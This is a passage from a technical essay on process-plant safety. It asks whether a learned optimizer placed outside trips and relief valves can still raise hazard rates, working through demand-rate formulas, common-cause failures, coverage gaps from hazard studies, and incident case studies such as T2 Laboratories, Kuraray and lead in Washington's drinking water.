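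Other mistakes go undetected because the test differs from the real event. A valve may close easily in a test but lack the force to close against full process pressure. A technician who checks a transmitter by applying pressure straight to its diaphragm will not discover a blocked connection to the vessel. Programmers who change the trip logic may introduce an error that appears only for an untested combination of inputs. Hauge and colleagues describe an installation where every emergency valve on the risers (the pipes that come up from the seabed) closed properly in normal operation but would not close at low pressure, one of the conditions they were installed for.

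SINTEF accounts for such cases by adding a constant to the PFD for failures that tests cannot reveal. Suppose one trip in 200 contains a fault of this kind that would defeat it on every real demand. The vessel's PFD then rises from 0.01 to 0.015, and changing τ does not reduce the extra 0.005. The 0.015 is an average over trips, since any particular trip either has the fault or does not. The figure of one in 200 is invented, and a realistic one is hard to find.

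The main functional safety standard, IEC 61508, therefore requires a calculation only for random hardware failures. It requires more rigorous development at higher integrity levels to control systematic failures. Carrone explains that software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic and the statistics of random failure do not apply to them, and that gaining high confidence through testing alone would take impractically long. SINTEF accepts that systematic failures are hard to predict but argues for estimating them anyway. Manufacturers' calculations often omit them and give failure rates ten or more times lower than those observed in plants. Field data are better in this respect because they include any systematic failure that a test or a demand has exposed.

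An old controller that never opened the feed valve more than halfway can hide a systematic failure as well as a misjudged rate of rise. Suppose the vessel's shutdown valve can close against the flow from a half-open feed valve but not from a fully open one, and technicians test it with no flow. Every trip in the plant's history will have succeeded, but the trip will fail if a demand arises with the feed valve fully open. The PFD of 0.01 is an average over the kinds of demand the plant used to have, and a new controller can change that mix.

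### The "Out of Control" incidents

The best-known figures on where such mistakes arise come from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet on why control systems fail. As FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports, it assigns a primary cause to each of 34 incidents:

| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Number of incidents (from the percentages) |
|---|---|---|
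| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

These figures are weak evidence for the claim they are often cited to support, that most failures are already in the system before it starts up. Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the share due to specification could plausibly lie anywhere from about 29 to 61 percent. HSE instead chose cases that showed how ordinary precautions would have prevented an accident. The incidents involve control systems in general, not only safety functions, and the analysis dates from the first edition in 1995. It also counts only failures that led to incidents, so it doesn't measure how often specifications are wrong.

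HSE maintained in the second edition that the findings still held. The offshore data give some support to the narrower point that design mistakes are common. Hauge and colleagues attribute 45 percent of the shared-cause problems in shutdown valves to design, 35 percent to operation, maintenance and modification, and 20 percent to the environment, though they call the weighting subjective. These figures suggest that mistakes made before start-up are a large part of the problem and that a λ measured for hardware in a laboratory leaves out most of them.

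### Multiplying the layers

The vessel's rupture frequency of 0.00001 a year came from multiplying the demand rate of 0.1 by two PFDs of 0.01. Even with independent layers, that product is only approximate. If technicians test the trip and the relief valve on the same day each year, the probability that both have failed averages 0.00013, not 0.0001, for the reason given above for two channels. Testing them six months apart lowers it to about 0.00008. Because the vessel has no margin, it misses its target with same-day tests and meets it with tests six months apart.

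A shared cause matters much more. Deposits from the gas might plug both the connection to the trip's transmitter and the inlet of the relief valve, or the same contractor might service both devices badly. If b is the fraction of each layer's PFD that comes from causes that disable both layers, the probability that neither acts is (1 − b)² × 0.0001 + b × 0.01.

| Shared fraction b | Both layers fail, per demand | Ruptures per year | One rupture in |
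|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0.000010 | 100,000 years |
| 1% | 0.00020 | 0.000020 | 50,000 years |
| 5% | 0.00059 | 0.000059 | 17,000 years |
| 10% | 0.00108 | 0.000108 | 9,300 years |

A b of 1 percent is enough to double the risk. The field figures of 11 to 15 percent do not apply directly here, because Hauge and colleagues measured them among units of the same kind, and a spring-loaded valve has little in common with an electronic trip. HSE's *Control systems* recommends this kind of variety, which should make b smaller. But an owner who wants to keep the simple product has to argue that b is well below 1 percent, and the evidence from like units is no reason to assume it is.

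### The reply that the remainder is tolerable

A defender of the irrelevance argument can accept all these numbers, because the vessel's design already allows for some failures. If the field data show that β is 12 percent rather than 5, the engineers can use 12. If the valves are less reliable than expected, they can add another valve or test more often. British regulators also look harder at weak designs. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for inspectors of major-hazard sites, calls for detailed inspection where a safety instrumented system is the only means of reducing a risk.

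This is a good reply to the objection that safety equipment is imperfect, but it holds only at the demand rate the engineers assumed. They assumed one demand in ten years, a figure suited to an ordinary pressure controller, before anyone proposed replacing that controller. Inspecting the trip cannot show whether an optimizer will send the pressure past 100 bar more often than that.

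## How the optimizer changes the number of demands, and what follows

The last premise of the irrelevance argument is that nothing the optimizer does can undermine the protection. An optimizer that has no access to the trip's settings or valves can still make this premise false by causing more demands than the designers assumed.

As demands increase, the product of demand rate and PFD grows without limit, but the true hazard rate levels off. This gives some support to the argument that an independent safety system makes the optimizer's behavior irrelevant to safety.

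### The hazard rate of one channel

Assume demands arrive at random at an average rate D, so the chance of none arriving within time s is e^(−Ds). The trip is the same single channel as before, with hidden failures at rate λ and a proof test every τ years.

If the channel fails at time t after the last test, it stays failed until the next test, at time τ, unless a demand comes first. The probability of that is 1 − e^(−D(τ−t)). If a demand does come, the pressure passes the trip point, the relief valve has to act, and whoever investigates finds the fault and repairs it before the plant restarts. Each hidden failure therefore leads to at most one hazardous event.

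The failure is about equally likely to happen at any moment between tests, so the chance that a demand finds it before the next test is the average over t:

(1/τ) × ∫ [1 − e^(−D(τ−t))] dt (from 0 to τ) = 1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ))/(Dτ)

Multiplying by the number of hidden failures per year gives the hazard rate:

H = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−Dτ))/(Dτ)]

When demands are much rarer than tests, the bracket is close to Dτ/2, so H is close to D × λτ/2, the product of demand rate and PFD. When demands are much more frequent than tests, the bracket approaches 1 and H approaches λ. Almost every hidden failure then meets a demand before a technician finds it, so more demands barely increase H.

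For the vessel, λ is 0.02 a year, τ is one year and the relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred:

| Demands per year (D) | Simple product, D × PFD | Hazard rate (H) | Ruptures per year | Multiple of the tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00097 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0074 | 0.00007 | 7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.00018 | 18 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0198 | 0.0002 | 20 |

So the defender is right that the rupture frequency has a ceiling. Even an optimizer that drove the pressure to the trip point every day could not raise the frequency above 0.0002 a year. But that is twenty times what the owner will tolerate. At that frequency, the company with a thousand such vessels would expect a rupture every five years instead of one a century. Most of the increase in risk also comes while demands are still infrequent. Going from one demand in ten years to one a year multiplies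 the risk by more than seven, while going from ten a year to a hundred raises it by only a tenth.

A better version of the argument starts from the ceiling. If λ times the relief valve's PFD is already below the tolerable frequency, the number of demands does not matter, at least for this kind of failure. For that, the vessel would need a λ of 0.001 a year, or one hidden failure in a thousand years. In the offshore data, shutdown valves alone had a λ of 0.097 a year, which would put the ceiling at about a hundred times the target.

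Testing more often is another remedy. D and τ affect H only through their product, so an owner can offset a doubling of demands by testing twice as often. The vessel needs about ten tests for every demand to stay within its target. That is ten tests a year at one demand a year, and about two a week at ten demands a year.

The reliability literature supports the formula for both rare and frequent demands. In *The Selection of Trip System Configuration*, Rushton uses the simple product only where λτ, Dτ and Hτ are all much smaller than 1, and refers readers to a 1982 paper by F. P. Lees for other cases. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand use the same product for rare demands and treat the function's own failure frequency as an upper limit for frequent ones.

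For intermediate demand rates, Tveit (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, checks the formula numerically. For a single channel with 0.1, 1 and 10 demands per test interval, an earlier calculation that Tveit cites gives hazard rates of 0.047, 0.357 and 0.888 times λ, and Tveit's own simulation agrees to within 1 percent. The formula gives slightly higher values of 0.048, 0.368 and 0.900 because it ignores repair time and treats λτ as small. Zimmermann and Hildebrandt (2024), in *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency*, derive closed formulas without such approximations for low, medium and high demand.

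### Demand modes in the standard

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, deals with frequent demands by sorting safety functions into three modes. In low-demand mode, the usual one in process plants, a function faces at most one demand a year. In high-demand mode, it also acts only on demand, but more than once a year. In continuous mode, it keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, as railway signaling does, so its failure can cause an accident directly.

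*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) explains that the standard rates low-demand functions by PFD and continuous ones by dangerous failures per hour (PFH). For high-demand functions, the standard allows either measure and gives no guidance on choosing between them. The choice matters here because a PFD target tightens as demands increase, while a PFH target stays the same.

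If more frequent demands moved the vessel's trip into high-demand mode, it would no longer comply with IEC 61511, although nobody had altered it. The trip has a λ of 0.02 a year, or 2.3 failures per million hours, which is in the SIL 1 band for PFH. Holding H to 0.001 a year at any demand rate would require a PFH of about 0.11 per million hours, which is in the SIL 2 band. In high-demand mode, but not in low-demand mode, IEC 61511 requires a SIL 2 function to keep working with one component failed, which a single-channel trip cannot do.

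The boundary at one demand a year is a convention. As demands increase from 0.9 to 1.1 a year, the vessel's hazard rate rises only from 0.0068 to 0.0079. Lundteigen and Rausand question the boundary's placement, and Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand call the division hard to justify in *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems* (2011). They add that the usual formulas miss the combined effects of tests, false trips and successful responses to demands. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* limits the λτ/2 formula to functions with at most one demand a year and at most two per proof test. Beyond that range, the simple product overstates H for a single channel, so it errs on the safe side.

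Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee work through a real kind of high-demand function. A drum collects gas from process equipment that needs to be depressurized, and a valve must open to send the gas to the flare when the pressure gets too high. A mechanical device backs it up, with a PFD that their figures imply is 0.01. They assume two to five demands a year and extend the calculation to twenty:

| Demands per year | Required PFD | Required SIL | Tests per year, if 0.0001 blocked outlets a year are tolerable | Tests per year, if 0.00001 are tolerable |
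|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 2 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 2 | 9 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2 | 18 | 180 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | 3 | 36 | 359 |

The SIL column applies to the looser target. Nobody will test a flare valve every day, and Lundteigen and colleagues point out that so many tests would wear out the equipment. In their example, the function's failure rates add up to 0.036 a year, so with the backup the frequency can never exceed 0.00036 a year, even without tests. That limit is 3.6 times the looser target and 36 times the stricter one.

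### What the ceiling assumes

The λ in the formula covers only random hidden failures, so no such ceiling applies to a trip programmed with the wrong limit. Even for random failures, the ceiling depends on how people run the plant and when demands arrive.

First, the plant must stop while the trip is under repair. If it keeps running, the trip can't respond to any demand during the repair, and the number of these demands grows with D. Tveit compared the two policies for a single channel whose repairs take one two-hundredth of the average time between failures. The hazard rate never rose above λ with the plant stopped, but with the plant running it reached about 6 times λ at a thousand demands per average channel lifetime and 51 times λ at ten thousand. Tveit considers running during repair unrealistic for a single channel, but an owner under commercial pressure might do it for a few days.

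Successful trips also add risk that H does not include. Rushton notes that shutting down and starting up are generally more hazardous than steady operation. An optimizer that causes ten demands a year causes about ten extra restarts, even if the trip works every time. Each trip also slams a valve shut, and if that wears the valve, λ rises and so does the ceiling.

The formula further assumes that demands arrive at the same rate whether the trip is working or dead. Let D₀ be the rate while it works and D₁ the rate while it is dead. Demands that meet a working trip do no harm, so the hazard rate depends only on D₁:

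H = λ[1 − (1 − e^(−D₁τ))/(D₁τ)]

Suppose the optimizer causes one demand in ten years while the trip is working, but ten demands a year while the trip is not working. The hazard rate is then 0.018 a year instead of 0.00097, which is nearly the full ceiling. The plant's records would show about 0.12 demands a year, hardly more than the designers assumed. The trip would fail on about 15 percent of them, even though its hardware was exactly as reliable as rated.

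This can happen without any intent by the optimizer. An optimizer that keeps learning on the plant receives a large penalty whenever a trip stops production, so it learns to keep the pressure well below 100 bar. If the trip then fails, the penalty disappears. Where higher pressure increases the reward, the policy may gradually raise it during the six months or so that a hidden failure lasts on average. A shared transmitter that reads low produces the same pattern more directly. Rushton also notes that a demand and a trip failure may have a common cause, which complicates the calculation.

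The ceiling holds despite this correlation, because each hidden failure leads to only one hazardous event before somebody repairs the channel. But an owner cannot rely on a low average demand rate to keep the rate of hazardous events far below the ceiling.

### When a demand works as a test

For a single channel, counting demands as extra tests does not help. A successful trip shows that the channel works, so there is nothing to repair, and a demand on a dead channel reveals the fault only through the hazardous event that the trip should have prevented.

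The PFD can nevertheless make more frequent demands look safer. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* approximates the average PFD as a function of the demand rate, assuming that demands also serve as tests. For the vessel, dividing H by D gives a PFD of 0.0097 at 0.1 demands a year and 0.0018 at ten. The PFD improves more than fivefold because demands shorten the periods when the trip doesn't work, but the rupture frequency rises more than eighteenfold.

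Redundant channels are different because more demands can make them safer. If either of two channels can trip the plant, one can still meet a demand when the other is dead, and technicians who check both channels after the demand can repair the dead one. Hidden failures start at a rate of 2λ, and when demands are very frequent, each lasts about 1/D before a demand reveals it. The chance that the second channel fails in that time is λ/D, so H is about 2λ²/D, which falls as D rises. Tveit derives the same limit for a pair whose repairs take no time.

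Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated two-channel systems and found that the hazard rate first rises as demands become more frequent, then falls as the demands begin to act as tests. Repair time limits this reduction. They warn that the standard high-demand formula can understate the risk in this middle range. The benefit also depends on people recording each demand, testing both channels afterwards and recording the results, because a trip can succeed while one channel has failed, and without follow-up that channel stays unrepaired.

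Common causes limit the gain far more than repair time does. A cause that disables both channels acts like a failure of a single one, so its ceiling is βλ. The table applies this to a vessel with two channels, yearly tests and a full check after every trip, taking the relief valve into account:

| Demands per year | Ruptures per year, one channel | Two channels, β = 0 | Two channels, β = 5% | Two channels, β = 12% |
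|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000006 | 0.000001 |
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.0000008 | 0.000004 | 0.000009 |
| 10 | 0.00018 | 0.0000006 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |

With β at 5 percent, the value in the 2013 design handbook, the ceiling is almost equal to the tolerable rate of 0.00001 a year. The argument then holds for random failures, and the owner does not need to know the demand rate. At the 12 percent suggested by the field data, the ceiling is 2.4 times the tolerable rate, and the demand rate matters again. So whether the optimizer is irrelevant to safety can depend on how carefully the plant keeps two valves from sharing a fault.

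### Do learned controllers cause more demands?

Better control can reduce demands, and economic optimization can increase them, sometimes in the same installation. Suppose the vessel's pressure fluctuates around its set point in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, rising through the set point ten times an hour. For a smoothly varying signal of this kind, the number of times a year that it climbs past the trip point is

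D = 87,600 × e^(−m²/2σ²)

where m is the distance from the set point to the trip point and σ is the standard deviation of the pressure. With σ = 2 bar, a set point of 89.5 bar gives 0.1 demands a year. If a learned controller halves σ at the same set point, such demands practically vanish.

An optimizer with a reason to run at high pressure will raise the set point, and with σ = 1 bar it can go to 94.8 bar and still cause only 0.1 demands a year. But a set point 1 bar too high would now cause about 11 demands a year, compared with 1.2 under the old controller. Real fluctuations do not follow a bell curve this neatly. The smaller margin also leaves less time to deal with stuck valves and lost cooling water, which cause many real demands.

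Some research points toward fewer excursions. Bloor and colleagues describe a controller for batch bioprocesses by Petsagkourakis and colleagues, who trained it on an approximate model and then let it adapt to a more detailed simulation that stood in for the real process. In that simulation, it outperformed a nonlinear model predictive controller by coping better with uncertainty and model errors. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control*, cite related work in which a learned policy accounts for the future effects of disturbances and so takes more robust actions.

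The learning methods also give reason to expect more excursions. Devarakonda and colleagues explain that some algorithms explore during training by adding random noise to their actions, which on a running plant means deliberate disturbances. Several methods also overestimate the value of some actions, creating false peaks in the estimates that the policy quickly learns to exploit. If such a peak lies near a pressure limit, the optimizer will drive the plant there. Newer algorithms reduce the problem by using the lower of two estimates and by smoothing them. Bloor and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee a stable control loop, and they recommend combining it with established control methods.

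None of these results gives a number of demands per year, and the usual measures are hard to convert into one. A constraint that holds on average can still allow rare, large excursions. A policy that exceeds a limit by 0.02 bar in every run has the same average overshoot as one that exceeds it by 20 bar in one run in a thousand, but only the second endangers the vessel.

Limits on the probability of a violation at each step are more useful, provided that they are strict enough. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps a year, so a 1 percent limit would allow more than 5,000 steps in violation each year. To allow only one ten-minute excursion in ten years, the limit would have to be about two in a million. The process limits usually lie inside the trip point, so not every violation is a demand. Still, a violation rate of 1 percent or even 0.1 percent in a simulator is very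 weak evidence of whether D is 0.1 or 10.

Plant trials take a long time to show that demands are rare. If demands arrive at random and none occurs in T years, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that D is below about 3/T. A month without a demand shows only that D is below about 36 a year. Showing that it is below the vessel's 0.1 a year takes thirty years of operation without a demand, or one year on each of thirty similar vessels. A simulator can cover thirty years in a few hours, but it includes only the upsets its programmers thought of.

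### Counting demands in a running plant

An owner can measure an optimizer's effect by counting how often the safety systems act. The oil industry already has a scheme for this, the American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754, which sorts process safety indicators into four tiers. The first two tiers cover releases of material. The third includes activations of safety instrumented systems and relief devices, and excursions beyond safe operating limits.

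Counting activations works much better for a whole site than for one vessel. A site with a hundred similar trips, each with a demand every ten years, would average ten activations a year. If an optimizer doubles that to twenty, the increase should stand out within a year, since twenty or more would occur by chance only about once in 300 years. The comparison requires a record of what caused each activation and whether the optimizer was in control at the time. False trips, which happen without any excursion, have to be counted separately.

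Excursions past the operating limits happen more often than trips and can give an earlier warning. But they are an imperfect substitute for trips, because an optimizer can produce fewer small excursions and more large ones.

Relief valve activations are worth counting separately because they can reveal an optimizer that pushes the process hardest while a trip isn't working. On the site with a hundred vessels, that behavior would raise total demands only from ten a year to about twelve, but demands that got past a failed trip and reached a relief valve would rise from one in ten years to almost two a year.

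## Hazards that no trip or relief device covers

The hazard rate levels off only for excursions that the trip can stop. Coverage is the set of hazardous events that engineers designed some protection layer to stop. An event outside that set causes harm as often as it occurs, with no PFD to reduce the hazard rate and no ceiling on it.

Suppose one in a hundred of the vessel's excursions is of a kind that neither the trip nor the relief valve can stop. The table compares ruptures from those excursions with ruptures from ordinary excursions.

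| Excursions per year | Ruptures per year, covered excursions | Ruptures per year, uncovered 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.00007 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.00018 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 1 |

Even at the original rate of one excursion in ten years, the 1 percent of excursions that no trip or relief device covers cause a hundred times as many ruptures as all the others. A better trip would not prevent any of these ruptures. To keep them within the owner's limit of 0.00001 a year, no more than one excursion in 10,000 could be uncovered, and ruptures from covered excursions already reach that limit.

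### How a hazard study sets the coverage

A hazard study, often a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), determines which hazards get safeguards. A team of engineers and operators divides the plant into sections and considers the variables in each, such as flow, pressure, temperature and composition. For each variable, they ask what could cause too much, too little or none of it, what the consequences would be, and what would prevent them. Where the existing safeguards look weak, they recommend another. An engineer then specifies each safety function for one hazardous event, setting the limit that triggers it, the safe state, and how quickly the plant must reach that state.

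The team bases its analysis on how it expects the plant to run. For the example vessel, it might have considered one feed gas, set points between 60 and 90 bar, and three operating modes (start-up, steady running and shutdown). An optimizer searches wherever its constraints allow, and the cheapest operating point may be a mixture or temperature that nobody on the team discussed. That point may be safe, but the trips' specifications are no evidence that it is, because nobody considered it when writing them.

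Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that process safety has always been about whether a disturbance can push the plant out of its safe operating envelope, whoever or whatever caused it. This agrees with the irrelevance argument, but he adds that software with authority over set points creates new ways to reach the edge of the envelope, through small changes that each look reasonable but together use up the margin. He offers no data and is thinking mainly of an optimizer that an attacker has manipulated, but an intact optimizer with a badly chosen objective could make the same kind of changes.

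### Relief that was too small for the reaction: T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon batch reactor. On December 19, 2007, during the company's 175th batch, the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people and injured 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) set out the causes in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

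In the first step of the recipe, molten sodium reacts with an organic compound, giving off hydrogen and heat. Operators let this heat raise the mixture to about 182°C, then started the cooling water. CSB considers inadequate cooling on the day of the accident the only credible cause, although it could not tell which part of the cooling system had failed. The failure of any one of several parts could disable the system, and the operator had no backup water supply ready.

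A rupture disk (bursting disc) on a 4-inch vent pipe, set at 400 psi (28 bar), protected the reactor. Employees told investigators that one of the owners, a chemical engineer, had sized it for the most hydrogen he expected in normal operation. When CSB tested the recipe in sealed cells, it found a second reaction. Above about 199°C, the sodium reacted with the solvent, and the pressure rose by about 32,000 psi a minute (37 bar a second). At that rate, it would rise from the disk's setting to the reactor's rated maximum of 600 psi in less than half a second. CSB concluded that once the second reaction had begun, a relief device of any size set at 400 psi would probably not have saved the reactor.

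The same 4-inch disk would probably have been adequate if it had been set to open at 75 psi. It would have opened during the first reaction, and the boiling liquid would have carried away heat and reactants before the second reaction could start. Because the fault was in the specification, no proof test would have revealed it.

T2's owners were probably unaware of the second reaction. One of them, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-liter reactor without going above 193°C, about six degrees below where that reaction starts. A design consultant had identified the need for a HAZOP, but CSB found no evidence that T2 did one. Three of the first ten production batches heated up unexpectedly. In July 2005, the company increased the batch size by a third, and CSB found no record that anyone analyzed how this affected the cooling and relief requirements. T2 then made 133 batches at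 the larger size before the explosion.

A defender of the irrelevance argument can fairly answer that T2 was badly engineered and that no learned software was involved. CSB thinks a thorough HAZOP would probably have led to the necessary tests. But a production optimizer might well make the same change T2 made in 2005. If trained on the plant's records, it would have had 133 completed batches in favor of the larger size and no record showing that the disk could not handle a runaway.

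### Relief that worked and injured people: Kuraray

At Kuraray America's plant in Pasadena, Texas, the relief system protected the reactor but led to injuries. The plant makes a plastic from ethylene, a flammable gas. On May 19, 2018, operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance when its pressure set off the relief system, which was designed to open at 740 psi. The system released 2,347 pounds of ethylene in less than three minutes and closed once the pressure had fallen. The reactor did not rupture, but the outlet pipe pointed sideways, toward an area where contractors were working, and their welding probably ignited the gas. According to CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022), 23 workers were injured, some while jumping from the second or third story to escape.

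CSB names the design of the relief discharge as the cause. If the gas had gone to a safe place, the same events should have hurt nobody. CSB also cites earlier disasters in which chemicals discharged by relief systems harmed people, including Bhopal in 1984 and a BASF plant in Cincinnati in 1990.

A series of ordinary decisions raised the pressure. A newly commissioned refrigeration system was already circulating chilled liquid, so some of the ethylene condensed and ran into the reactor. Operators warmed the reactor with steam, which boiled the liquid off and raised the pressure. That night's instructions set a target of 595 psi, although the written procedure allowed only 495 psi while operators were both heating the reactor and adding ethylene. An operator could have sent more gas to the flare, but he held back to stay within the plant's emissions permit.

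An optimizer could make the same mistake if its designers gave it a pressure target, a strict limit on flare emissions and no information about the relief setting. Its objective would then favor keeping the flare valve nearly closed while the pressure climbed.

A more reliable relief valve does not help when the relief discharge itself causes harm. The example vessel's trip fails on about one demand in a hundred, so the relief valve has to open about 0.001 times a year. Suppose its outlet pointed at a walkway and one opening in three injured someone. (CSB describes three relief discharges at the Kuraray plant since the late 1980s, one of which ignited, but three events are far too few for an estimate.) Injuries would then occur about 0.0003 times a year, thirty times the tolerable frequency of ruptures. An owner may tolerate injuries more often than ruptures, but the original calculation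 leaves them out.

Sending the discharge to a flare removes most of this danger, but flares also have limited capacity. Engineers size them for the valves they expect to open together, and an optimizer that runs several units close to their limits at the same time could make more valves open together than expected. Kuraray has since committed to modifying all its relief systems so that they discharge to a safe location, according to CSB (2023). It has also changed its operating limits so that production no longer relies on the equipment's design safety factors, according to a separate CSB notice.

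### Harm without an excursion: lead in Washington's water

Some harm develops while every variable in the plant stays within its limits. In the early 2000s, Washington, D.C., switched its drinking-water disinfectant from chlorine to chloramine, which is made from chlorine and ammonia, to reduce harmful by-products. The water then began to pick up lead from the city's pipes. At the peak in early 2004, a tenth of the homes sampled had lead levels above 59 parts per billion, according to *Elevated Lead in Drinking Water in Washington, DC, 2003–2004* (Guidotti, Calhoun and colleagues, 2007). Of the 6,170 addresses tested, 68 percent exceeded the federal action level of 15 parts per billion.

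The water contained almost no lead when it left the treatment plant. Lead pipes connected many older houses to the main, and a mineral crust had built up inside the pipes. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's review of corrosion control, EPA (2007), identified this crust as mainly lead dioxide, which is stable as long as the water contains plenty of free chlorine. Chloramine is a weaker oxidant, so the crust began to release its lead after the switch to chloramine.

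The disinfectant was probably not the only cause. Heavier use of chlorine in the mid-1990s and low and varying pH in the distribution system likely also contributed, according to a later EPA study summarized in Water & Wastes Digest's *EPA Releases New Study Evaluating Causes for Lead in D.C. Drinking Water*.

Researchers disagree about how much the lead harmed children. Marc Edwards of Virginia Tech and his colleagues compared blood tests from before and after the change. The share of young children with high blood lead rose from 0.5 percent to almost 5 percent in the second half of 2001, according to Science News' *Water-cleanup experiment caused lead poisoning*. Guidotti and colleagues found no correlation between lead in water and lead in blood among children who had both measured. But they say they cannot settle the question with their data, partly because the city had already taken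 steps to reduce exposure. The water utility also paid for their screening program.

In 2004, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) thought that the water might have caused a small increase in blood lead. CDC's *Important update* (2010) disclosed that a substantial number of the 2003 blood tests had been missing from that analysis. Edwards's comparison seems the better guide, because it starts before the lead levels rose. However, sources disagree on when the switch to chloramine happened. Samuels (2009), in *Lead and Children*, puts it in 2000, while Guidotti and colleagues give both 2001 and November 2002. Only the earlier dates fit a rise that began in 2001. Miranda, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Changes in Blood Lead Levels Associated with Use of Chloramines*, also linked a switch to chloramine in Wayne County, North Carolina, with higher blood lead in children, and the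 effect was smaller in newer housing.

No trip at the treatment plant could have prevented this, because no instrument there showed anything wrong. The evidence was in the water at household taps. EPA's *IOCCT Designation Letter* (2004) records that the utility's results for the year to June 2002 came from first-draw samples at 53 homes, in a system that supplies 130,000 locations. Renner's *Out of Plumb* (2009) reports that, according to an independent investigation, the utility excluded five samples with high lead levels at some point between 2001 and 2003, which hid part of the problem and kept the utility within the federal limit. According to EPA, the whole system received orthophosphate, a common additive that protects pipes from corrosion, from August 23, 2004, and lead levels fell.

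Few utilities would let software choose their disinfectant, but an optimizer might well adjust chlorine dose and pH to save on chemicals, and both are on EPA's list of contributors. Renner describes another route in Durham and Greenville, North Carolina, where the utilities switched coagulants (chemicals that clear cloudy water). The switch altered the water's chloride-to-sulfate ratio and corroded lead solder in household plumbing. An optimizer that blended coagulants by price could gradually shift that ratio.

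An optimizer can also damage pressure equipment without causing a trip. If it cycles the example vessel between 60 and 95 bar to follow electricity prices, every cycle adds to metal fatigue.

### When the excursion outruns the trip

A trip can also act too late, even if it is designed for the right event. The process safety time runs from the start of an excursion to the hazardous event. Within that time, the variable has to reach the trip point, the sensor has to detect this, the valves have to move, and the plant has to respond. The plant's response can take longer than the valves' movement.

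The speed of a set-point change affects how much time a trip has to prevent a hazard. Suppose operators heat a batch reactor to 180°C. A trip at 190°C shuts off the heating and starts full cooling, and a dangerous side reaction begins at 200°C. The temperature sensor sits in a protective metal tube, so its reading trails the true temperature by about 45 seconds during a steady rise. After the trip acts, the valves and the heat left in the system take another 15 seconds to stop the rise. The true temperature keeps climbing for about a minute after it passes 190°C. If it rises by r degrees a minute, it peaks at about 190 + r °C.

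If the heating valve sticks open as the temperature passes 180°C and the temperature keeps rising at the same rate, r, the process safety time is 20/r minutes. The trip stops the rise after 10/r + 1 minutes, which leaves 10/r − 1 minutes to spare.

| Rise (°C per minute) | Process safety time | Trip stops the rise after | Time to spare | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 min | 6 min | 4 min | 192°C |
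| 5 | 4 min | 3 min | 1 min | 195°C |
| 10 | 2 min | 2 min | None | 200°C |
| 15 | 1 min 20 s | 1 min 40 s | 20 s too late | 205°C |

The engineer who specified the trip assumed that the set point would rise by 2°C a minute, as in the written procedure. At this rate, heating the reactor from 100°C to 180°C takes 40 minutes. An optimizer rewarded for finishing batches sooner could save about 35 minutes by raising the set point by 15°C a minute. Most batches would still be safe, because the heating valve seldom sticks. If it sticks during one of these faster batches, the trip will act too late, even though it will pass its next proof test.

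A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should take no more than half the time between the trip point and the hazardous event. For this reactor, that limits the temperature rise to 5°C a minute. Lowering the trip point to 185°C would raise the limit to 7.5°C a minute but cause more false trips. These limits assume a constant rate, which is optimistic because a reaction that gives off heat speeds up as it gets hotter. Whichever remedy the engineer chooses, she has to know how fast the optimizer is allowed to move the set point.

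### Leveson's objection

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a property of the whole control structure, which includes operators, managers and regulators as well as valves and software. She rejects the idea that safety comes from a row of barriers. Each controller has to keep what it controls within certain constraints, and for that it needs feedback and an accurate model of what it controls. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or nobody enforces it, and they can happen even if every component works as specified.

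Kuraray's relief system and Washington's treatment plant both worked as specified. At T2, the missing constraint was a limit at a temperature that nobody had identified as dangerous. On this view, being outside the safety system does not by itself make an optimizer irrelevant to safety. The optimizer is one of the controllers, and its actions depend on a learned model of the plant that may be wrong under conditions where it has no data.

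Leveson's method of hazard analysis starts from the controllers' commands. For each command, analysts ask how it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it too long. Asking how it could be dangerous to withhold a command to Kuraray's flare valve leads analysts to the operator who was trying to stay within his emissions permit.

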